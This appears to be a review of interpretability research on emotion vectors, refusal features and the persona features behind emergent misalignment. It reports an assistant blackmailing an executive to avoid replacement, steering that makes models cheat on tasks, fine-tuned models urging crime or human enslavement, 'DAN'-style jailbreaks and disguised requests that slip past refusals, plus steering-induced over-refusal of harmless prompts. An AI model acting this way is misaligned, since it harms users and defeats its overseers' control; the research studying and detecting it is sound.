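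They then steered the model on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to about 77%. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the vector's correlation with preference before steering. This is hard to explain as general damage to the model, because damage would not shift preferences in the direction predicted for each vector.

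However, the steering was strong, at half the typical length of the residual stream across several layers. Steering the description of an activity could also change how the model interprets the activity. For example, steering with "blissful" may make the model read a tedious task as a pleasant one without changing its preferences.

Adding smaller vectors, up to a tenth of the residual stream's length, changed behaviour in a test where an AI assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs in one scenario. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it rarer.

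### Replications on open models

Hollowell repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories from Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a replication on Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, and *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses its own vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models. The table gives the correlation between human ratings and the main axes of the emotion vectors. The studies differ in their emotion lists, texts and sources of ratings, so small differences between rows mean little.

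| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | about 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the stories |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 | about 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the stories |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3, best single axis | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Valence replicates everywhere. Arousal is less stable, and Hollowell does not count it as replicated even though Gemma's figure matches Claude's. Arousal aligns consistently with the second axis only from layer 27 onwards. The median correlation fell to 0.43 with random subsets of 27 emotions instead of all 171.

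Hollowell also looked at where in ordinary documents each vector is most active. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the strongest token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions did worse, and the surrounding passages usually fit the emotion. But sixteen vectors for kinds of fear shared most of their top passages, and Hollowell says the group behaves like "a single racing-heart detector". The stories may be partly responsible, since their prompt asked for emotion to be shown through the body.

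Hollowell did no steering or ablation, so the replication covers the arrangement of the vectors but not their effects. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested the effects of eight emotion vectors, computed from human-written comments, in two small Qwen2.5 models. They removed the space spanned by these vectors while the model judged tweets as positive or negative, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random spaces, matched for the size of the change. Removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by an extra 2.39 percentage points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. These effects are small, and Khan and colleagues say they do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism".

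### Features or vectors

Computing a difference of means requires labelled texts but no sparse-autoencoder dictionary, so researchers can do it at any layer of any model whose activations they can read. The method produces a vector for every emotion on the list, whether or not the model represents that emotion as a distinct concept, and it can't find concepts that aren't on the list.

An SAE can find emotion distinctions that researchers did not label in advance. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) used texts about eight emotions and found 310 features at one layer that were strongly active on emotional text and almost inactive on neutral text. Some of these may represent distinctions that the eight labels miss, though others may only track the style of the texts. The results also depend on the SAE's dictionary, which may split a concept into several features or lack it altogether.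 Wu and colleagues gave up much of the ability to find unlabelled distinctions because they built their spaces from lists of emotion words.

Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the missing concepts could be the important ones. On this view, the model represents situations, such as an agent running out of options, and the "desperate" vector responds to them because people describe such situations in emotional language. The Tylenol result fits this reading just as well if "terrified" is interpreted as "somebody is in danger".

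Peiris also points out that steering with "desperate" made Sonnet cheat more on tasks without sounding desperate, whereas steering away from "calm" made it cheat more and sound agitated. I find this only partly convincing, because a desperate person can also write a composed email.

Peiris reports the one direct comparison between the two kinds of direction, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later model Claude Mythos Preview. The ten emotion vectors closest to an SAE feature for unsafe and risky code are all unpleasant and high in arousal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.13. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.02, so the link is real. But it is slight, since a cosine of 0.13 means that less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of those vectors. (The same document reports that pleasant emotion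 vectors can increase destructive actions.)

This still does not compare a fear feature with the fear vector from the same model. The closest comparison is in the six-emotion study, where plain vectors mostly beat scaled features on one outside dataset. The missing comparison would take little work, because Hollowell has released the 171 vectors for every layer of Gemma 2 27B, and Gemma Scope has SAEs for three of those layers.

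### Felt emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on an emotional human's and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They add that this does not imply any subjective experience, and that their work "neither resolves" the question of whether machines can have such experience "nor depends on any particular answer". Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance whether or not the actor has those feelings.

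Wu and colleagues also say that their results do not imply sentience. Their abstract speaks of inducing "affective states" in the models, but they measured the emotional tone of the text. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) warns against treating geometry or probes as evidence even of human-like emotional understanding, which is a weaker claim than saying that models feel emotions.

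Some findings on Sonnet also differ from what we would expect of a human emotion. The same vectors are active for the user, the assistant and characters in a story, and they follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect this kind of lasting state, using dialogues in which a character hides an emotion or talks about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They do not rule out a lasting state. The model could store one in a form that their method misses, or look the emotion up from earlier text when needed.

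## Features that raise or lower refusal

A refusal is easier to check than an emotion because it appears in the text. To find what drives refusals, researchers usually compare harmful requests with similar harmless ones, such as asking for instructions to build a bomb and asking for instructions to bake a cake. They use these pairs for contrastive selection or to compute a difference-of-means vector.

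The bomb request is harmful, and the model is also about to refuse it. Features for weapons, for danger in general and for the words "I'm sorry" would therefore all pass the test, though only some of them are involved in deciding to refuse.

### The cost of amplifying one feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal features without using a contrasting prompt. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates to a high value, counted refusals on 250 test prompts, and chose the feature with the strongest effect.

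| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature had the effect its label described, but at the higher setting the model refused two thirds of harmless prompts and its MMLU accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model was answering incorrectly rather than refusing. On MMLU, it chose option C disproportionately often.

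Clamping a feature for Western philosophy could reduce the scores even more. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests much of the damage comes from holding any feature at an abnormally high value, rather than from a trade-off between safety and ability. The philosophy feature was also active during the same Molotov refusal, so being active during a refusal is very weak evidence that a feature causes one.

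Telling the model in a system prompt to consider safety reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29.4%, slightly lower than with the stronger clamp, and left both benchmark scores almost unchanged. It worked less well on single prompts from WildGuard, where the model refused 69.5% of the harmful ones. Steering Llama 3.1 8B produced the same pattern as steering Phi-3. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and the GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 60.7%.

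### Selected and random features in Qwen3

He and colleagues tried to steer the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models to refuse everything, harmful or not, using their own SAEs. They chose the layer by comparing harmful and harmless examples, then searched for features active during a single refusal to help with hacking.

The table covers four of the six combinations of model and test set. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The mixed set combines ordinary instructions with harmful requests from several benchmarks.

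| Model and test set | Requests | No steering | Random feature | Selected feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, WildGuard | Harmful | 26.3% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| | Harmless | 4.3% | 5.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, mixed set | Harmful | 41.7% | 0.3% | 66.7% |
| | Harmless | 0.9% | 0.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, XSTest | Harmful | 68.5% | 2.3% | 95.0% |
| | Harmless | 3.2% | 3.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, mixed set | Harmful | 76.0% | 1.2% | 93.0% |
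| | Harmless | 0.8% | 4.3% | 28.5% |

In the other two combinations, the selected feature raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 59.5% to 76.0% for the 1.7B model on XSTest and from 40.5% to 54.9% for the 4B model on WildGuard.

Steering with the random feature, used as a control, almost eliminates refusals of harmful requests. This is unexpected, because a harmless change in a random direction should leave the refusal rate roughly the same. He and colleagues conclude that random steering disrupts the model indiscriminately. Their measure can't distinguish disruption from compliance, because it counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so gibberish gets the same score as a harmful answer. The control does show that disrupting the model isn't enough to produce these phrases, but a fairer control would use random features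 that damage the text about as much as the selected feature does.

Refusals of harmful requests also rise to a peak as steering strength increases, then fall almost to zero, presumably because the text breaks down. He et al. chose their strengths from these curves, which they had measured on the same test sets, so the results in the table are close to a best case.

### Apologising, refusing and recognising harm

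Counting refusal phrases also classes a reply as a refusal when it apologises and then answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines how often this happens with a different kind of refusal, where a model declines a factual question because it does not know the answer. Kazei steered Qwen3 1.7B along three directions: one from a classifier, one from a Qwen-Scope feature and one found by direct optimisation. Steering along each direction turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like a refusal, but only about a third of those replies went on to refuse, and the rest gave an answer.

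Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced real refusals at the same rate of one in three. Steering therefore seems to do little in this model beyond supplying the opening words. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the openings became full refusals under very strong steering, but only 30–40% under milder steering. Kazei also found that the features behind the effect include some for apology, hedging and official language. Refusals of harmful requests may be more stable, since chat models are trained to give them, but researchers would have to read the whole reply to find out.

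Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate recognising harm from refusing. They studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs trained on the base models, which they first checked carried over to the chat versions. For each of seven categories of harm, they looked for features that were aligned with the difference-of-means vector and affected the first word of the refusal. They treated the features that appeared in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and those that appeared in only some categories as harm features.

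If the model recognises harm first and then refuses, weakening the harm features should also weaken the refusal features. Doing so weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for a random set of features a hundred times larger. The order in which the features activate also fits this explanation, since harm features tend to be active on the dangerous words, while refusal features peak on the formatting tokens just before the reply.

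Disguising a harmful request can weaken a model's refusal features more than its harm features. Yeo and colleagues compared requests worded to look harmless with plain versions of the same requests that the model refused. When the disguise worked and the model answered, the refusal features were 73% weaker than on the plain version in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. When the model refused despite the disguise, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. The harm features in Llama were just 10% weaker even when the disguise worked, so the model apparently still represented the harm when it answered. In Gemma they were 49% weaker, which suggests that the disguise also interfered with recognising the harm.

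Sorting features by how many categories they appear in is a rough method, since a general danger feature would count as a refusal feature. A more direct check would use texts in which harm and refusal occur separately. A harm feature should be active on a news report about a bombing, and an apology feature on a shop's letter about a late delivery.

### Refusal or collapse

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also studies disguised requests. Its test set, GUISE, has 900 requests that hide a harmful aim behind a plausible role or task, such as a film's crowdfunding campaign used to hide money laundering. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. An AI model wrote the requests and revised them until another model, the base model Qwen3.5 4B, complied with most of them, so the high rate of harmful answers without steering is deliberate.

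Ding and colleagues classify each reply as a refusal, "other safe", collapsed or harmful. A refusal must be coherent and explicit. An "other safe" reply avoids the harmful aim without declining. A collapsed reply is empty, repetitive, contradictory or otherwise unusable. A reply that opens with a disclaimer and then gives harmful details counts as harmful.

| Method | Harmful | Refusal | Other safe | Collapse |
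|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| SAE-SSV* | 78.4% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 23.7% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| REINS with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 8.3% | 2.3% |

Refusal-SAE cut harmful answers by 25 percentage points, but it also raised collapsed replies by 19 points and made refusals slightly rarer. CorrSteer-A, which adds features that correlate with refusing, cut harmful answers by 47 points. Refusals accounted for 20 of those points and collapsed replies for another 20.

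REINS first lets the model begin an unsteered answer, which the user never sees, and identifies the features that support that beginning. It then generates the real answer with those features set to zero. Over the first eight tokens, it also strengthens a few features that are more active in refusals than in neutral or harmful answers. Ding and colleagues found that suppression alone made many replies safe without turning them into refusals, while strengthening alone increased refusals but left many harmful answers. This would make sense if the disguise had already made the model likely to answer and strengthening the refusal features did not undo that.

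That ablation is the best evidence that strengthening refusal features is not enough. Refusal-SAE's poor score is not good evidence for this, because Ding and colleagues' version of the method suppresses features that are more active on harmful prompts. They attribute the method to O'Brien and colleagues, who instead amplified a refusal feature.

Results were weaker in two other models. In the 2B version of Qwen3.5, REINS reached only 43.9% refusals, with 12.8% collapse. In Gemma 3 1B, the one instruction-tuned model, no method brought harmful answers below 51.7% or refusals above 21.3%. The refusal rate of REINS in the 4B model was between 61% and 64% under all three AI judges, but their rates of harmful answers for unsteered models differed widely. Averaged over nine models, the rate on GUISE was 72.9% with one judge and 46.3% with another. The rise in refusals is therefore more certain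 than the size of the fall in harmful answers.

Without the gate, REINS changed 26.4% of the 4B model's answers to harmless multiple-choice questions and lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 50.0% to 45.4%. The gate avoids this by allowing steering only when the features active on the prompt resemble those of harmful prompts. It opened for 99.3% of harmful test prompts and 3.5% of harmless ones, and with it REINS changed only 0.1% of the multiple-choice answers. But it is unclear why a model with such an accurate gate needs steering at all. Returning a fixed refusal message whenever the gate opened would have refused 99.3% of the harmful prompts, compared with 62.7% for steering. The gate might miss more harmful prompts if they were disguised in ways it was not calibrated on, but steering would not switch on for those prompts either.

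### Predicting side effects

A cheaper way to limit damage would be to avoid features that steer badly. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether such features can be spotted in advance, using 300 features in each of four models. The idea is that adding a feature's decoder direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$ changes a later feature $j$ by roughly

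$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,(g_j \cdot d),$$

where $g_j$ describes how sensitive feature $j$ is to each direction in the residual stream. A direction that overlaps with many of these sensitivities will disturb many features. Duan did not compute them, but used simpler statistics such as how close a feature's decoder direction lies to others, how often it is active alongside them, and how strongly it affects the logits.

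Predictions from these statistics had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.63 (1 is a perfect ranking) with the number of later features disturbed. The most useful statistic differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that Duan predicted would steer cleanly disturbed about a quarter fewer other features, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to steer badly (0.209 against 0.281), but they were not significantly more consistent from one text to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, they disturbed only about 4% fewer.

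This gain is modest but real, and whether it applies to refusal is unknown. Duan sampled features regardless of their meaning and gave each a small push at a single token of Wikipedia text. Refusal studies use much larger pushes over many tokens, and the side effects that matter are wrong answers and refusals of harmless requests. The several refusal features O'Brien and colleagues found in Phi-3 would make a good test because their side effects are easy to measure.

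### Refusal directions without an SAE

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single difference-of-means vector could control refusal in many chat models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this account incomplete. Yeo and colleagues treat the vector as an upper bound for their features to approximate. They also used it to choose those features, and the two methods damaged ordinary text about equally. In their study, the SAE helped separate harm from refusal but did not provide better control.

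Kazei's three directions are 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet they have nearly the same effect on Qwen3's opening words. Steering successfully with a feature therefore does not show that it is the direction the model uses to refuse. Because the effects are so similar, there is also little reason to prefer the SAE feature for steering. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor He and colleagues compared their features with a plain vector, and the main comparison in *REINS* includes only SAE methods.

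Steering with plain vectors can also produce broken text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama 3.1 8B, and left SAE features to future work. With one difference-of-means vector, an AI judge's rating of sycophancy in arithmetic conversations rose from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, while coherence fell to 4.2. At half the steering strength, coherence was 9.2 but sycophancy barely changed.

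## Persona features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In emergent misalignment, a model makes harmful suggestions in answer to questions that didn't ask for them. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model. Fine-tuning is a short round of further training on a small set of examples, in this case about 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers were harmful only in that they contained security holes, but the model began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects and even argued for enslaving humans.

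OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) compares two models' answers to a request for ten quick ways to make money. The ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables, while a version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

That example comes from OpenAI's main study of the effect, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, which came out in June 2025 and was later published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They had GPT-4o write good and bad answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and personal finance. Training on bad answers in any one area made the model broadly misaligned, while training on good answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect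 than cartoonish errors such as telling people never to see a doctor. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so it can't just be a loss of safety training.

The study's misalignment score is the share of answers to 44 open-ended questions that a grading model marks as malicious, illegal or unethical. One question is what the model would do as ruler of the world.

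### From two million features to ten

Model diffing compares a model's features before and after further training. For this comparison, Wang and colleagues used an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o, with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active at each token. They trained it on the base model and its pre-training text because they expected the concepts behind emergent misalignment to form during pre-training. They then applied the same SAE to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

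The first step was to run each model on the 44 questions, average every feature's activation over the tokens, and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

Wang and colleagues averaged $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They numbered the features by average increase, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest.

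A feature's activation may rise without affecting the answers, so Wang and colleagues next steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They added each feature's decoder direction at every token, at 0.4 times the typical size of the activations. For each of the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, they then tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The table lists the ten features with the strongest effect under that limit.

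| Feature | Label | Texts that activate it most | Rank using training data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters | 58 |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages of bad advice | 73 |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by characters in stories | 47 |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic reversals of common sense | 795 |
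| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Mixed narrative texts | 573 |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down events | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing review | Hostile reviews | 316 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Below 1,000 |

How much a feature rose was a poor guide to its influence. Nine features rose more than the toxic persona feature, and the last feature in the table ranked 573rd by size of rise. Without steering, the study would have had no good way to choose among the many features that changed.

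Wang and colleagues used the same 44 questions to rank the features, choose the best ten of 1,000 and measure their effect, so the results are somewhat inflated. Some of the ten probably scored well partly by chance.

### The toxic persona and the sarcasm features

Wang and colleagues based the label for #10 on several kinds of evidence. The web texts that activate #10 most include a transcript of two German airmen in the Second World War laughing about the people they had shot at. In real chats, it is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Its decoder direction promotes words such as "killing", "attackers" and "executions". When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with it, the model's answers resembled those of a comic-book villain and included a wish for unlimited control over everybody's life.

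This evidence would also fit a feature for toxic language in general. The argument for a persona comes mostly from jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play an unrestricted character, such as "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), while others use a pretext such as historical research. Feature #10 has a higher peak activation on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time, and than on an ordinary request 96% of the time. So the feature is closely tied to playing a transgressive character. But the persona label doesn't fit perfectly, because one of the feature's top web texts is a news report about an award for sexist remarks, and its narrator is not a villain.

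The sarcasm features may be involved in emergent misalignment because deliberately bad advice on the web is often sarcastic. One of the top texts for #89 tells yoga students to crash to the mat and land on their necks, and another explains how an executive can foster a hostile workplace. Predicting such text requires some representation of a writer who recommends the opposite of what is sensible, and so does predicting the fine-tuning data. In chats, the three main sarcasm features (#89, #31 and #55) are most active when the user asks for a sarcastic assistant. Their decoder directions are more similar to one another than those of random features, but the three features are clearly separate.

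### Steering and early warning

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting the direction from fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Because steering worked both ways, the effect is unlikely to come from general damage to the model. According to OpenAI, subtracting the direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI also describes steering as a "blunt instrument", because answers sometimes broke off or stopped making sense at the strengths needed.

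The rise in #10 also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. This is impressive, but the models were all made in much the same way, from GPT-4o and synthetic data that was either entirely good or entirely bad. The feature barely rose after training on human-written data, such as vulnerable code from public repositories, even though some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers. Those models were also rather incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think they were showing a different effect. They may well be right, in which case the feature detects only one kind of misalignment.

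The most useful result for safety is that feature #10 can rise before misalignment appears in a model's behaviour. With good and bad examples mixed in a dataset of 6,000, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature rose substantially when only 5%, or 300 examples, was bad and the behavioural score was still zero. The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the 44 questions too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

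A rise in #10 could therefore warn developers about a dataset before the model visibly misbehaves. It is less clear how often the warning would be false. The models trained on 5% bad data were not misaligned by the study's own measure, so a threshold low enough to catch them would no longer separate misaligned models from aligned ones perfectly. It might still be a good way to find bad training data. (Anthropic has since monitored features in a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, during its training.)

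Wang and colleagues admit that their test was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, and they had questions that brought it out and a grading model that could detect it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so little else had changed inside the model.

They partly addressed this by ranking the features again without the 44 questions, using only 100 examples from each training set. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still in the top 100, as the last column of the table shows. An auditor who didn't know what to look for could therefore have found them by reading a hundred labels, but would still have needed a behavioural test to learn which of the hundred features mattered. The other six features would have been much harder to find.

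### A character the model already knew

Wang and colleagues trace emergent misalignment to pre-training, when a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad car advice rewards whatever makes that advice more likely, including imitating a malicious character. The model then also imitates that character's views on money, power and people.

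A toy calculation shows why this could happen quickly. Suppose a model gives 99% of its weight to a helpful assistant and 1% to a saboteur, and a piece of bad advice is 50 times as likely to come from the saboteur. By Bayes's rule, one such answer would raise the saboteur's weight to about 34%, and a second would raise it to about 96%. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes's rule, but it also favours the character more likely to give the training answers. The explanation also requires that fine-tuning can produce a general saboteur more easily than a character who lies about cars and is honest about everything else. This is plausible, since the second character must be much rarer in human writing.

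To test one step in this explanation, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measured its loss on the training sets. A lower loss means that the model assigns the answers a higher probability. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Activating this feature alone therefore reduces the same loss that fine-tuning on incorrect advice is meant to reduce.

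Further support comes from reinforcement learning, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when a grader rewarded bad answers. A reward is a single number, so the model couldn't copy a villain's way of talking from it, as it might from thousands of written answers. In its chain of thought, the trained model sometimes described itself as having another persona, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

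Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out something already in the model, though not necessarily a persona.

An SAE trained only on the base model can show that fine-tuning strengthened existing features, but it has no latent for any feature that fine-tuning created. This weakens the argument that the model already represented the persona before fine-tuning, because the method partly assumes that conclusion. The conclusion is still hard to dismiss, since steering with #10 changes the original model's behaviour, but new features could also contribute to emergent misalignment.

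Misaligned models are also easy to repair, as we would expect if training had only switched the model's character. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) urge caution about such results in *An Emergent Mirage*. In Qwen2.5 14B, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to be enough, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they matched the lengths. Fast repair in one experiment may therefore reflect a change in style as much as in character.

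### The assistant feature

If fine-tuning strengthens one character, it should weaken the previous one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a post from December 2025, examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. OpenAI calls the feature that fell furthest, #-1, the "assistant persona" feature. It is most active on the token that opens each of the assistant's messages. The web texts that activate it most are practical explanations for consumers, which sound rather like ChatGPT. Adding its direction makes answers clear and neutral, and subtracting it makes them whimsical.

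Strengthening this assistant feature through steering brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. No other feature whose activation had fallen worked as well, and the other nine in the top ten all increased incoherence.

Many of the assistant features that could repair a misaligned model had only a limited ability to misalign the original model when subtracted from it, whereas the toxic persona feature could do both. OpenAI infers that the misaligned personas drive the misaligned behaviour while the assistant features protect against it. This is reasonable, because a model that loses the assistant's manner could become whimsical, for example, rather than malicious.

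However, a strong push towards calm, practical explanation might improve the answers of almost any misbehaving model. The experiment therefore shows that restoring the feature is enough to suppress the misbehaviour, but not that losing it was an important cause. The repairing features also include one for sad news and one for quotations in official announcements. Neither has an obvious connection to an assistant, and they may simply make the model sound serious.

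### Blocking the features during training

If persona features cause emergent misalignment, preventing their activations from rising should prevent it. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 20 features that could both induce and repair misalignment, then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice again with an extra penalty. The penalty applied only when one of the 20 features moved beyond its original activation in the harmful direction, so the model could still change in other ways.

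Penalising the chosen features cut emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six subjects. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data almost as well as before. Penalising random features did not work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the result on questions they had not used to choose the features, which avoids the main problem with OpenAI's selection.

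The misalignment came back when training continued for more epochs (passes through the data), even under a strong penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then copied activations from the original model into the blocked layer, and the misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer. When they searched the layer again, they found new features that could steer the model, so the blocked features were the easiest route to misalignment, but the model could learn another one.

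### Finding features by attribution

Diffing needs two closely related models, one misaligned and one not. It also selects candidate features by how much they changed, which is a poor guide to their influence. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) avoid both problems by looking for the features that made a particular bad answer more likely.

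The direct way to find out would be to set the activation along a feature's direction to its average value, and see how much the loss on the bad answer rises. With two million features this would take two million runs. Feature attribution estimates all the results from a single gradient, $g_t$, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the activation $x_t$ at token $t$:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

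Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over many prompts. Suppose that moving one unit along $d_i$ lowers the loss by 0.2, and that the activation is 3 units above average in that direction. Then $\delta = 0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$, so removing the excess should raise the loss by about 0.6. A direction with the same gradient but average activation scores zero, because it did not cause the answer on this prompt, even though it could have. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant throughout the change, which is often untrue when the change is large. It also uses the activation's whole component along $d_i$, so it is closer to directional ablation than to feature ablation.

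Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model trained on wrong health information and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers, each pair to the same prompt. They averaged $\delta$ over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the good answer's average from the bad answer's. The 100 features with the largest differences included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 from diffing did, and their average effect was larger. They found the same with 148 pairs from a model that agreed too readily with users' beliefs.

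The same feature ranked first in both cases. It is most active on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other feature in either top 100.

This complicates the persona account a little. A provocative tone is less like a character than #10 is, and it is odd that it makes a model agree with people. Perhaps extreme language suits both a villain and a flatterer. Or features like this one may push the model away from its usual measured manner, and its output then depends on the prompt.

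### Tracing the features to web documents

If the personas come from pre-training, researchers should be able to find the kind of text they came from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to do this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Vetter and colleagues first repeated the diffing, but compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that features for medicine or law would largely cancel out. Most of the features that became more active had no obvious connection to alignment. They used the feature labels to choose 126 candidates across the four models, and 25 of these induced misalignment when steered. Steering the strongest, a jailbreak persona feature in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared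 with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tuned version of that model.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 random features from among the 200 that had risen most. In the three models for which they give averages, the highest misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. Steering hard with just any feature that rose is therefore not enough to make a model malicious. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature rose did not predict how well it steered.

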